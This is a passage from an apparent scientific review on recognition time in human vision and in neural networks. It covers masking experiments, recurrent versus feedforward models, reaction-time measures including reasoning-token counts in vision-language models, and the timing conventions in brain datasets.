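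With a mask, recognition of the minimal fragments rose significantly between 200 and 500 ms and again between 1 and 2 seconds. Without a mask, it rose between 500 ms and 1 second, stayed the same up to 2 seconds, and rose again when the fragment remained until the student answered. These are averages over only ten fragments, and the gain from longer viewing varied widely among them. Recognition of the fly rose from 0% at 200 ms with a mask to 80% with unlimited time, but recognition of the suit rose only from 34% to 46%.

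Students who saw fragments for 200 ms, followed by a blank screen, recognised 45% of them, as many as those who saw them for 500 ms before a mask. Leaving the screen blank instead of showing a mask therefore helped about as much as another 300 ms of viewing. Eye movements could not have produced this gain, because nothing remained on the screen to look at, so the brain must have kept some trace of the fragment and gone on using it.

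Benoni and colleagues also doubt that eye movements explain the gains at longer exposures. The fragments covered only 3 degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of two thumbs at arm's length, and the students were asked to keep looking at a central cross. They don't think people were filling in hidden parts either, because nothing covered the fragments and recognition took much longer than for Tang and colleagues' partial objects.

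They instead propose that the first feedforward sweep produces possible objects, and that the brain then uses top-down signals to search the fragment for the expected parts. If one possibility is a man in a suit, for example, the brain might look for a tie, a shirt and a jacket, and try another object if it can't find them. A whole picture contains so many clues that the brain can usually skip this check.

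Their case against the accumulation of noisy evidence is less convincing. They argue that accumulation models usually concern choices between two answers about a changing stimulus, such as a field of moving dots, while their students had to choose from thousands of possible names for a still picture. But a still picture also produces noisy activity in the brain, and more possible answers could slow accumulation. As with partly hidden objects, longer exposures and masks can't distinguish a slow build-up of evidence from a top-down search.

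### Matching objects across views

People also take several seconds over tasks that involve comparing pictures. Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, showed people three pictures at a time. Two showed the same object from different angles, and the third showed another object, often a very similar one. In one version of the task, people had up to ten seconds to pick the odd one out. In another, they decided which of two pictures matched a sample. The objects ranged from chairs and cars to computer-generated shapes that nobody had seen before. More than 500 people completed about 35,000 trials with over 2,000 sets of pictures.

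On a scale where guessing scores 0% and a perfect result scores 100%, people scored 78% and the best network 44%. The task had three options, so these scores correspond to about 85% and 63% of answers correct. The best network was the largest version of DINOv2, a feedforward network that learned from unlabelled pictures. It processed each picture separately, and a simple classifier then compared the results. A version with one-thirteenth as many weights scored about 32%, so making the network bigger helped only moderately.

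People usually took several seconds to answer, and longer on the sets where DINOv2 did worst. The correlation between the network's accuracy and people's reaction times was −0.29, so accuracy explained only about 8% of the variation in those times. Reaction times also include much more than recognition, because people have to move their eyes between the pictures. They shift their gaze about three times a second, so looking once at each picture takes about a second, and comparing details requires looking back and forth.

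Bonnen, Wagner and Yamins (2024), in *Algorithmic and architectural constraints on human 3D visual inferences*, tested the roles of time and eye movements separately. People who saw an object for 100 ms, followed by a mask, could match it to a new view about as well as a linear decoder using recordings from macaque IT. With unlimited time, people did much better than the decoder. In laboratory experiments with 97 people, those who had unlimited time but had to keep looking at the centre of the screen did significantly worse than those who could move their eyes. At least part of the benefit of time therefore came from eye movements.

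This is compatible with Benoni and colleagues' view that eye movements mattered little for their fragments. The eye-tracking study for the 2024 benchmark used pictures that covered up to 10 degrees so that people would have to move their eyes to see all the details clearly.

Memory may be needed to combine these views. Patients with damage to the medial temporal cortex, a region beyond IT that is important for memory, performed about as well with unlimited time as healthy people did after a brief glimpse. In *Medial temporal cortex supports object perception by integrating over visuospatial sequences*, the same researchers propose that this region combines what the eyes pick up at successive points. Other researchers dispute its role in perception. *Perceptual processing in the ventral visual stream requires area TE* reports that perception depends on TE, the front part of IT, but not on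 the neighbouring rhinal cortex, which is part of the medial temporal region. Erez, Lee and Barense (2013), in *It does not look odd to me*, also note disagreement over whether medial temporal structures do anything besides memory.

Researchers later built two models to close the gap between people and networks. In *Incorporating foveal sampling and integration to model 3D shape inferences*, Fu, Bonnen and Darrell (2025) built a network that selects small patches of a picture, processes each separately and combines them in sequence, much as a person combines several looks. In preliminary tests, it separated views of the same object from views of different objects more cleanly than DINOv2 did. But its choice of patches was noisier than people's gaze and gave too much weight to the background.

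The other model matched people without imitating their eye movements. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested VGGT, a network trained to estimate depth and camera position from several views of the same scene. For each pair of pictures, VGGT outputs confidence scores for matches between parts of one and parts of the other. The researchers took the picture with the least confident matches as the odd one out. VGGT scored 83.0% on the scale above and people scored 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A smaller version of DINOv2 scored 28.5% when the researchers simply compared its outputs for the three pictures.

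VGGT processes the pictures together in a single feedforward pass through 24 layers, which take their input from DINOv2. A suitably trained network can reach the accuracy people achieve after several seconds this way, so their accuracy doesn't prove that the task requires loops or eye movements. People can't process the pictures together in one glance because they see sharply only near the centre of their gaze.

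For each trial, the researchers also found the first VGGT layer from which the correct answer could be read and after which it stayed stable. People's average reaction time rose by about 31 ms for each layer later this happened, from roughly 3.2 to 4.2 seconds. The correlation was 0.80 when averaged over groups of similar trials, but only 0.16 across individual trials after the researchers allowed for the network's confidence. They caution that the same trials may simply be difficult for both VGGT and people, even if the two don't solve them in the same way.

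### Separating the uses of extra time

At least five processes could produce the gains in these experiments. The times in the table are rough estimates, especially the last.

| What people do with the time | Time needed | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Use loops between or within visual areas | About 10 to 100 ms per round | Keep the picture and gaze fixed, and block one route between areas |
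| Accumulate noisy evidence | Under 100 ms to more than a second, depending on the signal | Show several identical glimpses and test whether accuracy improves only as much as averaging predicts |
| Move their eyes | About 250 ms for the first movement, then a third of a second each | Remove the picture when the eyes move, or after a set number of movements |
| Use memory and top-down hypotheses | About 150 ms to several seconds | Give a hint before or after the picture |
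| Compare the picture with offered labels | About half a second for two names, longer for many | Show the labels only after the picture has gone, or offer none |

Accumulation can improve accuracy even if the brain does nothing new with the picture. Suppose each glimpse gives the viewer an equally strong signal with independent noise. Adding up n glimpses multiplies the signal by n but the noise by only √n, so

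d′ after n glimpses = √n × d′ after one glimpse

A viewer with a d′ of 1.05 is right about 70% of the time when choosing between two equally likely answers. Four glimpses with independent noise would double d′ to 2.1 and raise accuracy to 85%. Real noise is partly shared between moments, so the gain should usually be smaller. If d′ more than doubled, that would suggest the brain had started to process the picture differently.

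Experimenters can isolate the effect of eye movements by limiting their number instead of the exposure time. In one experiment in *Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps* (2025), each of 277 scenes disappeared after the viewer had made two or four eye movements, and the viewer then described it. Comparing these descriptions with ones given after equally long viewing with the eyes fixed on one point would show how much the movements themselves contribute.

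To test what people gain from knowing what to look for, Kang and colleagues had 100 people answer two-choice questions about 960 pictures online. People saw the question either after the picture or both before and after it. They viewed the picture for 80 ms or for as long as they liked, and a mask always followed.

| | Question only after the picture | Question also before it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 66.9% correct | 68.7% correct |
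| As long as they liked | 75.8% correct | 81.0% correct |

Knowing the question in advance added 1.8 points at 80 ms but 5.2 points when people controlled how long they saw the picture. This suggests that people used the extra time to search for the relevant part of the picture. Memory could also account for some of the 5.2 points, since people who saw the question only afterwards had to answer from memory. Either way, the benefit of longer viewing depends on the task as well as on the picture.

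Top-down hypotheses may also involve much of the brain. *Spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object recognition under uncertainty in humans*, which combined MEG from 24 people with fMRI from 25, describes varied activity across large-scale brain networks when people try to recognise objects under uncertainty. This activity is recurrent in a broad sense, but adding loops to a model of the ventral stream would not reproduce it.

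Comparison with labels is easier to rule out in some experiments than in others. Benoni and colleagues offered no labels, and Mayo and colleagues showed labels only after the mask. In Ollikka and colleagues' experiment, comparing the image with the labels could have helped only when viewing time was unlimited.

### How much of the gain comes from visual recurrence?

Recurrence within the visual system is a plausible explanation for much of the gain over the first 250 ms. People rarely have time to move their eyes in this period, and recordings from monkeys show that IT activity becomes more informative about difficult objects then. Mayo and colleagues' results between 17 and 250 ms fit this explanation, but accumulation could produce a similar improvement.

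None of these experiments shows how much recurrence contributes to recognition over several seconds. In Benoni and colleagues' experiment, recognition rose by 51 points, from 18% after 200 ms and a mask to 69% with unlimited time. Removing the mask at 200 ms accounted for 27 points of this gain. Visual recurrence could explain all 27, but so could accumulation or top-down hypotheses that use the remaining trace of the fragment. The other 24 points required a longer look at the fragment, and the same processes could have contributed to them, perhaps along with small eye movements.

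Loops in visual cortex could in principle keep improving object recognition for seconds, since even a loop that takes 100 ms could run 20 times in two seconds. To confirm that this happens, researchers would need to record object information in visual areas that keeps growing while the gaze and picture stay the same, and show that blocking the loops stops the growth.

For larger pictures, some of the gain from several seconds of viewing may come from additional feedforward processing. Each eye movement brings a new view to the retina and starts another feedforward sweep. A person who looks at a picture for three seconds gets about ten such views, while a standard network processes the picture once. Having more and sharper views could explain part of the person's advantage, even if recurrence within each view added nothing.

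## Giving networks a processing time

People can often give a better answer after a longer look, but a standard network gives only one answer to each picture, after a fixed number of calculations. To compare networks with people over time, researchers need networks whose answers can change as they run. They usually add recurrence and let the network process the same picture for several steps.

### Unrolling a recurrent layer

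Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, used a simple form of recurrence. Each layer receives the current output of the layer below and its own output from the previous step. Apart from some standard scaling operations, layer n at step t computes

h(t, n) = f(B × h(t, n − 1) + L × h(t − 1, n) + b)

Here h(t, n) is the list of activities in the layer, B contains the weights on signals from the layer below, and L contains the weights on signals within the layer. The constants in b shift each unit's activity up or down, and f sets negative values to zero. At the first step there is no earlier activity, so the L term disappears and the layer works like an ordinary feedforward one.

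If the network has just one such layer and the picture x stays the same, three steps look like this:

1. h(1) = f(B × x + b)
2. h(2) = f(B × x + L × h(1) + b)
3. h(3) = f(B × x + L × h(2) + b)

For a single unit with B × x = 1, L = 0.5 and b = 0, the activity is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it approaches 2 with more steps. The response therefore changes over time even though the picture stays the same.

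Unrolling treats these three steps as three layers. The first layer computes h(1) and passes it to the second, which computes h(2) and passes it to the third. All three layers receive the picture and use the same weights. The unrolled network is feedforward because no signal travels backwards or sideways. Its output is also 1.75.

In a network with several recurrent layers, signals can take many routes. Spoerer and colleagues' network had seven layers and ran for eight steps. Its longest route from picture to answer goes up seven times and sideways seven times, so it involves 14 calculations in a row, the same number as in a 14-layer feedforward network.

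### The same computation in a different size

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues from this equivalence that recurrence is not the key missing ingredient in models of vision. The equivalence holds for any recurrent network that runs for a limited time, and programmers train most recurrent networks in their unrolled form.

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept that a recurrent network can be unrolled into an equivalent feedforward network, but point out that the feedforward network is larger. A recurrent network reuses the same connections at every step, while a physical copy of its unrolled version needs a new set for each step, so a brain might have room only for the recurrent one. The recurrent network can also run for longer when a picture is difficult, whereas a feedforward network has a fixed depth.

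A deep network can be folded into a small recurrent one only if repeating the same calculation is useful. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe evidence that it often is. ResNets whose layers had to share weights performed about as well as ordinary ResNets.

They also note that real neurons respond gradually, because electric charges and chemical signals take time to move. Even a feedforward circuit of such neurons has a time course, so a response that changes over time does not prove that neurons are connected in loops.

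### Other ways to give a network a time course

Psychologists have long explained reaction times with drift-diffusion models, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold and triggers a response. These models fit human data well but can't take a picture as input. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* describes RTNet, which puts a network in front of an accumulator. At each step, RTNet draws the network's weights at random from learned ranges, so the same picture produces a slightly different output each time. The accumulator adds up these outputs until the evidence for one answer reaches a threshold.

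Other designs use the layers of a feedforward network as a clock. The table compares them with recurrence and noisy accumulation.

| Design | What happens at each step | Where the analogy with human time fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent steps | Signals pass through the same connections again | The researcher decides how many steps there are and in what order the layers update |
| Early exits | The picture passes through a few more layers, which end in their own classifier | Each layer computes its output once, whereas V1 keeps responding while IT responds |
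| Cascade | All stages work at once and pass on what they have computed so far | The number of stages limits how long processing can continue |
| Noisy accumulation | The whole network processes the picture again with slightly different weights | Later passes only average out noise, whereas the pattern of activity in IT changes over time |

### From steps to milliseconds

To compare steps with reaction times, researchers usually assume a straight-line relationship:

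reaction time = delay + milliseconds per step × number of steps

The delay covers processes that the network leaves out, such as the response of the retina and the movement of the hand. Suppose a network needs 2, 4 and 6 steps for three pictures, and people respond to them in 450, 500 and 550 ms. A delay of 400 ms and 25 ms per step fit these times perfectly. Another network that needs 20, 40 and 60 steps fits just as well with 2.5 ms per step. The correlation between steps and reaction times is the same in both cases, so even a perfect correlation can't show how long a step lasts in the brain.

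Researchers also have to decide which connections take time. Spoerer and colleagues distinguish "engineering" time, in which signals pass through every layer within one step and only recurrent connections take a step, from "biological" time, in which every connection takes a step. A seven-layer network gives its first answer after one step in engineering time and after seven in biological time. If the only recurrent connections are within layers, the calculations differ only in their timing. If the network also has feedback from later layers, the two schemes combine different signals at each step, so the network computes different things.

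One way to limit this freedom is to vary the time that people have and check whether the best number of steps changes with it. In *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks*, 36 people looked for a target in rapid series of pictures, at 13 to 160 ms per picture. Recurrent networks processed the same series with different numbers of steps per picture. The number of steps that best predicted people's answers increased with exposure time. This happened only in networks whose activity carried over from one picture to the next, although recurrent networks that processed each picture separately predicted people's answers about as well overall. The result supports matching more steps to longer exposures, but it does not establish how many milliseconds a step represents.

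### Stopping when the network is confident

Spoerer and colleagues trained their recurrent network and several feedforward ones to name objects in photographs. The recurrent network was right on 64.4% of ImageNet test pictures, compared with 62.7% for a deeper feedforward network with the same number of weights (28.9 million). The feedforward network had 14 layers, as many as the longest route through the recurrent one, so greater maximum depth does not explain the difference. But the recurrent network went through its layers eight times and so did more calculations in total.

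The researchers then let the recurrent network stop early on easy pictures. At each step, it gives every possible answer a probability p, and they measured its uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

With two possible answers, the entropy is 1 bit if both have a probability of 50%, 0.47 bits if the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0.08 bits if they are 99% and 1%. The network stops when the entropy falls below a chosen threshold, and the number of steps it has taken is its reaction time. A threshold of 0.5 bits would stop it when one answer reached about 90%, while a threshold of 0.1 bits would make it continue until it was almost certain. A lower threshold therefore gives slower but usually more accurate answers.

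When the threshold was set so that the recurrent network did as many calculations on average as a given feedforward network, the two were about equally accurate. Recurrence therefore reduced the number of weights needed, but not the number of calculations. The recurrent network had to run for longer to be more accurate than feedforward networks of similar size.

To compare these reaction times with people's, the researchers used data from 20 people who saw 96 pictures of isolated objects for 500 ms each. The participants pressed one of two keys as quickly as possible to say whether the object was animate. The researchers trained classifiers to make the same decision at eight points in each network, and counted how many points it took to reach the threshold. They chose the threshold that gave the best correlation with human reaction times, then tested it on pictures and people they had left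 out.

The recurrent network trained on ecoset, a collection of photographs chosen to reflect everyday human experience, predicted reaction times better than every feedforward network. One of these feedforward networks was an unrolled version of the recurrent network with separate weights for each step, 212.7 million in total, and it recognised objects more accurately than the recurrent network. When the recurrent network was trained on ImageNet instead, two feedforward networks predicted reaction times about as well. No network predicted a person's reaction times as well as other people's reaction times did.

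The comparison with the unrolled network suggests that repeating the same calculation matters, not just doing many calculations. However, some of the recurrent network's advantage could come from its classifier, which could carry evidence over from one step to the next, while each classifier on a feedforward network worked separately. *Empirically Identifying and Computationally Modeling the Brain–Behavior Relationship for Human Scene Categorization* describes a similar procedure for scenes, again counting steps in a recurrent network and layers in a feedforward one.

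A network with eight steps can also produce only eight different reaction times. In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) point out that training through every unrolled step uses a lot of memory, which limits the number of steps. They used a training method that makes the network settle into a stable state, which let them run it for 40 steps in most tasks. For their reaction time metric, they added up the network's uncertainty over the whole run instead of stopping the network.

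In one task, the network classified whether two dots lay on the same object. Its activity began at the dots and gradually filled the object, and its total uncertainty was higher when the dots were further apart, which is also when people take longer to answer. The researchers did not train the network on human reaction times, so this similarity came from the task and the network's design.

However, the total uncertainty does not show when a network would decide. Uncertainties of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 over four steps add up to 2, as do four values of 0.5. If each network answered once its uncertainty fell below 0.2, the first would answer at the third step and the second would not answer at all. This network runs for the same number of steps on every picture, whereas a person has to stop at some point.

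### Network size and performance

If recurrence lets a brain do more with limited space, a small recurrent network should perform as well as a much deeper feedforward one. Nayebi, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues tested this in *Goal-Driven Recurrent Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream* (a 2021 preprint of work they published in 2022), using networks with loops within layers and feedback between layers.

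Adding standard recurrent circuits to a six-layer network helped only slightly, and less than making the network wider or deeper. Circuits worked better when they had both gates that controlled how much of the incoming signal to keep at each step and a bypass that let the first signal reach the next layer unaltered. The researchers then used an automated search to improve these circuits and the connections between layers. A typical network from the search had about half as many layers and three-quarters as many weights as a 34-layer feedforward ResNet, and was almost as accurate on ImageNet.

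Nayebi and colleagues treated each step as 10 ms and compared the networks' object solution times with those that Kar and colleagues had measured in IT. A feedforward network has no steps, so they spread its layers over the period from 70 to 260 ms. Each layer of an eight-layer network would stand for about 24 ms. They also mixed units from neighbouring layers to give feedforward networks a smoother time course, which improved their match with IT.

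The best recurrent networks matched the order in which inferior temporal cortex (IT) solved the pictures better than a 152-layer ResNet did. The best matches came from accurate networks with few units, the counterpart of neurons. The number of weights, the counterpart of connections, was less closely related to performance. Nayebi and colleagues conclude that recurrence in the ventral stream helps to balance performance against the number of neurons. They base this on a pattern across models and did not vary the number of neurons in a brain.

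Predictions of individual IT responses give less support to recurrence. When the same weights were used to predict the response at every moment, recurrent networks predicted late responses better than a feedforward network did. But the feedforward network's output ended soon after the 100 ms picture did, so there was no output from which to predict late responses. When it received the picture continuously, it predicted late responses slightly better than the best recurrent networks, though it did worse on early ones.

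Fitting new weights for each 10 ms bin removed any clear advantage. Prediction accuracy fell from early to late responses by a similar amount for shallow, deep and recurrent networks, whereas Kar and colleagues had found that deeper networks fitted late responses better. The accuracy of predicting one monkey's IT responses from another's fell by a similar proportion. Some of the late response may therefore be specific to the individual animal, in which case no network trained only to recognise objects could predict that part.

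### Answering at a beep

In *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* (Subramanian, Price and colleagues, 2025), the experimenters decided when people had to answer. People who choose when to answer tend to take longer over difficult pictures, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time from that of difficulty.

The 148 participants, recruited online, chose one of 16 categories by clicking a button when they heard a beep. The beep came 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 ms after the picture appeared, and the delay was the same throughout each block of trials. The picture stayed on the screen until they answered. Some people saw colour and grey pictures, and others saw pictures with added noise or blur. Accuracy rose gradually with time in all these conditions. At 500 ms it was close to chance, and people often couldn't click in time.

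The study compared people with four designs:

- ConvRNN, a recurrent network of the kind that Spoerer and colleagues used.
- MSDNet, which has early exits.
- SCAN, which has early exits that focus on selected features and a final answer that combines them.
- CNet, a cascade. The researchers also tested a serial version, in which the stages worked one after another.

Each network produced five answers, which the researchers compared in order with people's accuracy at 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 and 1,500 ms. The gap between the first two answers therefore represented 400 ms, and each later gap represented 200 ms. The number of steps correlated strongly with the number of calculations in every network, but that does not make a step equivalent to any particular length of human processing time.

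The two versions of CNet came closest to the human curve. They were also the only networks whose accuracy over time had a correlation of more than 0.5 with people's across object categories. ConvRNN did worst overall. On noisy or blurred pictures, even the CNets were much less accurate than people. Human accuracy rose at nearly the same rate at all levels of noise and blur, and no network reproduced this pattern.

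The networks also had different training goals, which weakens this seemingly strong evidence against recurrence. Training allowed only the CNets to make more errors in their early answers, which encouraged gradual improvement. The serial CNet fitted the human data about as well as the parallel one, so the training goal may have mattered more than the cascade.

The result also doesn't directly contradict Spoerer and colleagues' result. They tested whether a network is slower on the same pictures that people are slower on, while the benchmark mainly tested whether a network's average accuracy rises at the same rate as people's does. A network could do well on one test and badly on the other. Human times in the benchmark included finding and clicking one of 16 buttons, and people could move their eyes. People's gain in accuracy between 500 and 900 ms may come largely from having enough time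 to click, which none of the networks had to do.

### Fifteen networks and 17 viewing conditions

Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, tested whether recurrence helps networks to match people on the kinds of picture that are supposed to need it. They took 80 pictures of isolated objects from eight categories, including cats, buses and bananas, and changed them in 16 ways:

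- Two conditions added light or heavy clutter behind the object.
- Four covered 40% or 80% of the object with black blobs, either many small ones or a few large ones.
- Four deleted the same proportions of the object.
- Four placed a complete cover over the object, with small or large holes that left part of it visible.
- Two scrambled either the coarse or the fine detail.

A seventeenth condition used the unaltered objects on a grey background. Each picture appeared for 50 ms, followed by either a blank screen or a 300 ms noise mask. The analysis included 218 people, each of whom did only part of the experiment.

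The mask lowered accuracy in the eight hard conditions, where people averaged below 90%, but had no significant effect in the nine easy ones. Conditions with larger mask effects had longer reaction times, with a correlation of 0.92. Maniquet and colleagues take both results as signs of recurrent processing. Slow accumulation of evidence and high accuracy in the easy conditions could also help explain these results, as with partly hidden objects.

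The researchers then tested nine recurrent and six feedforward networks. The recurrent networks had sideways connections, feedback or both, and ran for five steps. Two of the feedforward networks were deeper versions of simple ones, built to have about as many weights as the larger recurrent networks. They trained all the networks on ImageNet and then on 32,000 pictures of the eight categories, without the blobs, deletions and other alterations used in the test.

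Larger networks were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69 between accuracy and the number of weights. The correlation was stronger in the hard conditions (0.75) than in the easy ones (0.55). VGG16, a feedforward network with 110 million weights, was the most accurate. After allowing for size, recurrent and feedforward networks differed in accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points, which was not significant.

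Size also predicted whether networks and people found the same conditions difficult. Across the 17 conditions, VGG16's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.85. The two deeper feedforward networks reached 0.80 and 0.77, higher than every recurrent network in their families. The effect of size was about the same whether or not people saw a mask. If a mask removes recurrent processing, recurrent networks should have matched people better when there was no mask.

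Maniquet and colleagues acknowledge that their data were not well suited to finding such a difference, because people found much the same conditions difficult with and without a mask. The networks never received a mask, unlike the recurrent AlexNet that Tang and colleagues tested.

Recurrence did make a difference to which categories the networks confused, but not in the expected direction. Among recurrent networks, larger ones had less human-like confusions (a correlation of −0.84), while feedforward networks showed no significant trend. The average correlation with people's confusions was:

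| | Recurrent networks | Feedforward networks |
|---|---|---|
| People saw a mask | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| People saw no mask | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The recurrent networks' disadvantage was smaller when people saw no mask, as one would expect if recurrence contributed more to people's answers then. But this is only weak evidence, because the human confusions were not very reliable. Two halves of the participants' data correlated at only 0.43 with a mask and 0.36 without one.

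### How strong is the case for recurrent models?

The studies disagree less about accuracy than it may seem. Spoerer and colleagues found that recurrence gave a 1.7-point advantage over a feedforward network with the same number of weights. Maniquet and colleagues compared only 15 networks, which is probably too few to detect a difference that small. An earlier paper, *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* (Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte, 2017), found that recurrent networks recognised partly covered digits better than feedforward networks of roughly the same size. Those networks were trained to recognise covered digits, whereas the networks in the 2025 experiment had not been trained on covered objects.

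How researchers measure size also matters. Maniquet and colleagues counted weights, but they note that recurrence improves performance without adding units. If size is measured in units, their results are compatible with those of Nayebi and colleagues. Both counts matter for a brain, because neurons and connections take up space and use energy.

The better evidence for recurrent models comes from timing, such as reaction times to individual pictures and the order in which IT solves them. Maniquet and colleagues looked only at the networks' answers after a fixed number of steps, so their experiment could not test whether the networks match this timing. It does show that adding loops to a network is not enough to make its answers more like people's, even on pictures for which people seem to need recurrence.

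### Networks that grow in breadth, depth and time

In most of these comparisons, researchers chose the number of layers and steps themselves. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, let training determine them. They started with a recurrent network that had six layers, 48 channels (sets of units that detect the same feature) per layer and five steps, and trained it to minimise

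total cost = error + λ₁ × breadth + λ₂ × depth + λ₃ × time

Each λ sets the penalty for using a resource. A high penalty on depth, for example, favours a network with few layers, which may then need more channels or steps to stay accurate. The researchers trained more than a thousand networks with different penalties, mostly on small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories.

Breadth, depth and time could partly replace one another. Among networks that were right at least 70% of the time, 32 were efficient, meaning that no other network used less of one resource without using more of another. They had 7 to 40 channels and two to six layers, and ran for about one to five steps. Time mattered most when the network was small. Raising the penalty on time from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy from 88% to 85% when breadth and depth were not penalized, but from 54% to 38% when both were heavily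 penalized.

Recurrence can substitute for depth, but the two affected errors differently. Shallow and deep networks tended to fail on different pictures, while the penalty on processing time had little effect on which pictures a network got wrong. Butkus and colleagues suggest that extra steps refine a computation rather than change it.

Most of the networks could also use more steps for some pictures than for others. They took longer when part of a picture was covered, although their training included no covered pictures. The time they took for each picture correlated with human reaction times at 0.30, or 0.26 after allowing for the picture's difficulty. These correlations are modest, but the training used no human data.

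The measure of time is the average step number, weighted by how much each step contributes to the final answer. If step 1 contributes 70% and step 5 contributes 30%, the measured time is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 steps. The network still computes all five steps, so it saves no time on an easy picture, unlike a person who answers early.

### Reasoning tokens as a reaction time

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, offer another possible measure of processing time. Many of them write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, in pieces of text called tokens. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) used the number of tokens as a counterpart of reaction time in visual search.

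People find a red T among black Ts about equally fast however many letters there are. If the other letters are black Ts and red Ls, neither colour nor shape alone identifies the target, and each extra letter makes the search longer. Wick gave both tasks to several models, with 4 to 32 letters per picture, and compared the results with about 76,000 human trials from an earlier study.

The number of tokens barely changed in the easy search. In the harder one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used about 5 more tokens for each added letter when the target was present. Across the kinds of display, its average token count correlated at 0.73 with average human reaction time.

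The details were less human-like. In the harder search, people needed 9.2 ms per letter when the target was present and 25.7 ms when it was absent, since they had to check more letters before saying no. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite order, using 5.0 tokens per letter when the target was present and 2.9 when it was absent. This reversal did not occur in every difficult search. When all the letters were black and the model had to find a T among Ls, it used 3.8 tokens per letter with a target and 12.5 without one, which is the human order.

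A more basic problem is that token counts leave out some of a model's processing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which adjusts how much it reasons to the task, typically used only about five tokens in the harder colour search but was still right 98% of the time with 32 letters. The search must have taken place in calculations outside those tokens. These models process the whole picture before they write their first token, and this uncounted work is the part most comparable to a person's first glance. The token count also depends on how much text a model has learned to write.

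A low token count doesn't mean that a task is easy for the model. In another test, Wick showed the models only vertical bars and asked whether any bar was tilted. GPT-5.5 was always right, but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when it had to confirm that a set of tilted bars contained no vertical one. Claude used very few tokens and was right on only 51 of 100 trials, no better than guessing.

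## How timing choices raise or lower alignment scores

Researchers often summarize how closely a network resembles a brain with a single number, an alignment score. It may measure how well the network predicts neural responses, how similarly the network and the brain sort pictures, or how well the network matches people's choices. All these scores depend on how long the pictures appeared and when the researchers measured the response. Anyone who uses a public dataset accepts most of these timing choices.

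### The timing built into public datasets

Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark, compares networks with recordings from monkeys and with people's choices. THINGS is a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Several laboratories have recorded responses to these photographs with EEG, MEG or fMRI, or with electrodes in macaques. The Natural Scenes Dataset contains fMRI responses to photographs of everyday scenes. None of these experiments used a separate mask.

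| Dataset or test | Picture | What follows | Response used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Score, monkey IT | 100 ms | 100 ms blank | Average firing from 70 to 170 ms |
| Brain-Score, people's choices | 100 ms | Two possible answers | The answer chosen |
| THINGS EEG | 100 ms | 100 ms blank | Time course; each study picks a window |
| THINGS MEG | 500 ms | 800 to 1,200 ms blank | Time course; each study picks a window |
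| THINGS fMRI | 500 ms | 4 s blank | Blood-flow response over several seconds |
| Natural Scenes Dataset (fMRI) | 3 s | 1 s blank | Blood-flow response over several seconds |
| THINGS, macaque V1, V4 and IT | 200 ms | 200 ms grey screen | Time course, or an average over a window |

The EEG and MEG times appear in *Sparse Visual Aggregation and Direction-Aware Temporal Encoding for Zero-Shot Neural Visual Decoding* (2026), and the macaque times appear in *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data*.

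In the EEG series, a new picture starts every 200 ms. If a picture first affects the EEG after about 80 ms, the next one begins to contribute at about 280 ms. The first full second of the response therefore includes responses to four later pictures. If the order is random, averaging over repeats cuts this unwanted activity about ninefold for test pictures, which have 80 repeats each, but only by half for training pictures, which have four.

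Other macaque experiments used faster series. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (2024) describes recordings from seven monkeys who saw pictures for 83 ms each, with gaps of 83 to 150 ms. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, each picture lasted 120 ms and the next followed without a gap. The researchers counted spikes from 40 to 160 ms in V1 and from 70 to 160 ms in V4. If signals take 40 ms to reach V1, the next picture arrives there at 160 ms, when the V1 counting window ends. The same window would be too long for the series in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, where each picture lasted 60 ms, also without gaps, so the next one would reach V1 at about 100 ms.

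The window from 70 to 170 ms has become a convention for IT. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) still uses it, citing consistency with earlier studies.

The macaque THINGS recordings leave more of the choice to the user. *THINGS Ventral stream Spiking Dataset (TVSD)*, by Papale, Wang and colleagues, provides both full time courses and averages over time windows. According to *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), each average comes from a window centred on the peak of that site's response. This accommodates sites with different delays but can miss a smaller response well after the peak. The decoders in *A modular semantic-structural pipeline* instead used the first 200 ms after onset for all areas. With typical delays, that includes about 160 ms of the response in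 V1 but only 100 to 120 ms in IT.

*BBScore* (Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari, 2026), a lecture on a newer benchmarking program, lists 68 tests based on these macaque recordings. The tests differ in brain area, monkey and direction of prediction, and in whether they divide the response into bins of 10, 25, 50 or 100 ms. Two studies can therefore report different scores for the same network on the same recordings without either having made a mistake.

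### Why fMRI mixes early and late responses

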